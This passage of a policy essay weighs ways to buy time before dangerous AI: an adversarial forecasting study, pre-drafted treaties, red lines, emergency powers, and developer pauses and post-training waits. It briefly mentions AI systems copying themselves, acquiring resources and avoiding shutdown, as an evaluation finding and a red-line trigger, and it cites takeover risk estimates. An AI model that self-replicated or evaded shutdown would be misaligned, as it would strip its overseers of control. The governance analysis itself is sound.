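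Carlsmith's calculation assumes a disaster but doesn't cover how people would interpret it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* comes closer to addressing this. For that study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

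One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate roughly eightfold, to about 1%, but they would still be far from alarmed. Because that finding might never come, the institute expected resolving the question to narrow the gap of nearly 20 percentage points by only about one. Weeks of argument had not narrowed it much either.

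By Bayes' rule, a second finding as strong as the first and independent of it would raise the sceptics' estimate to about 8%, and a third would raise it to about 42%. People who start out very sceptical could therefore become very worried after a few independent pieces of evidence, but not after one. Similar break-ins would have much less effect, because each would add little to the evidence from the first. The groups were small, and sceptics who predicted that their estimate would be 1% might react more strongly to the actual finding, or explain it away.

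### Drafting the treaty first

Governments could save time by preparing an agreement before they need it. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties, with the main duties, wording and enforcement methods settled before a crisis and separate modules that negotiators can adapt to events. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had existed for years before there was enough political support to adopt it. But the amendment took effect only in January 2019, so preparation shortens negotiation more than ratification.

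Chatham House also suggests that governments postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement, who bears the costs and how much sovereignty states give up. This would make a draft easier to start but possibly useless when the crisis comes. These questions held up the test ban for years and are still holding up the Pandemic Agreement. A draft test ban without inspection terms would have saved Kennedy and Khrushchev very little time.

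Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have tried to fill that gap. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a group of states that limits the size of training runs and the most dangerous kinds of research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other. As written, the plan comes much closer to meeting the test of fit than anything governments have proposed since July. But it is a researchers' proposal, and it does not yet include the concessions that negotiators from the two countries would have to win from each other.

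Governments could also save time by agreeing in advance on "red lines", which set out what they will not tolerate and what happens when somebody crosses the line. If a red line prohibited AI agents from copying themselves onto computers outside their developer's control, officials wouldn't have to argue first about whether such an event was serious. They would still have to agree that it had happened, which is why Chatham House also wants countries to investigate incidents jointly.

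National emergency powers could cover the months before a treaty takes effect. Under Chatham House's proposal, a government would automatically gain powers when a defined trigger was met. It could demand a company's data, temporarily restrict its operations and contact other governments, subject to courts and public scrutiny. AI safety institutes, which already test models and work with each other, would have a formal role in the response. In July 2026, such powers could have let an American institute stop similar tests at every developer within days. But these powers would not bind China, and a temporary order might expire before the treaty was ready.

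### Slowing the other clock

Developers can also give governments more time by slowing down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

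Anthropic's pause in pretraining until January may be substantial for the company but not for the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues during the pause, and Anthropic can use what it learns once pretraining starts.

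Waiting before using a finished model for AI research has more effect, because it recurs with each new model and interrupts the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
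|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's medians from wide distributions. The longer wait is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If dangerous AI were six model generations away, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

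Even the legal proposal is modest compared with the time a treaty takes. Using Christiano's figure, a treaty that takes 3.6 years has a 23% chance of arriving before superintelligence. Five months of slower development would raise that chance to about 28%. A prepared text that cut the process to 18 months would instead raise it from 23% to 54%, and doing both would raise it to 64%. The 18 months is an assumption, but preparation could help more than slower development because negotiation takes up so much of the delay.

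Competition with China makes a much longer slowdown difficult. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the offer of an agreement was serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

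Christiano worries that a slowdown may not hold unless developers first improve their security, because anyone who steals a dangerous model or the methods behind it could continue work that its developer has stopped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and expects security repairs to take months, possibly 6 to 12. He forecasts about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within that year if nobody slows down.
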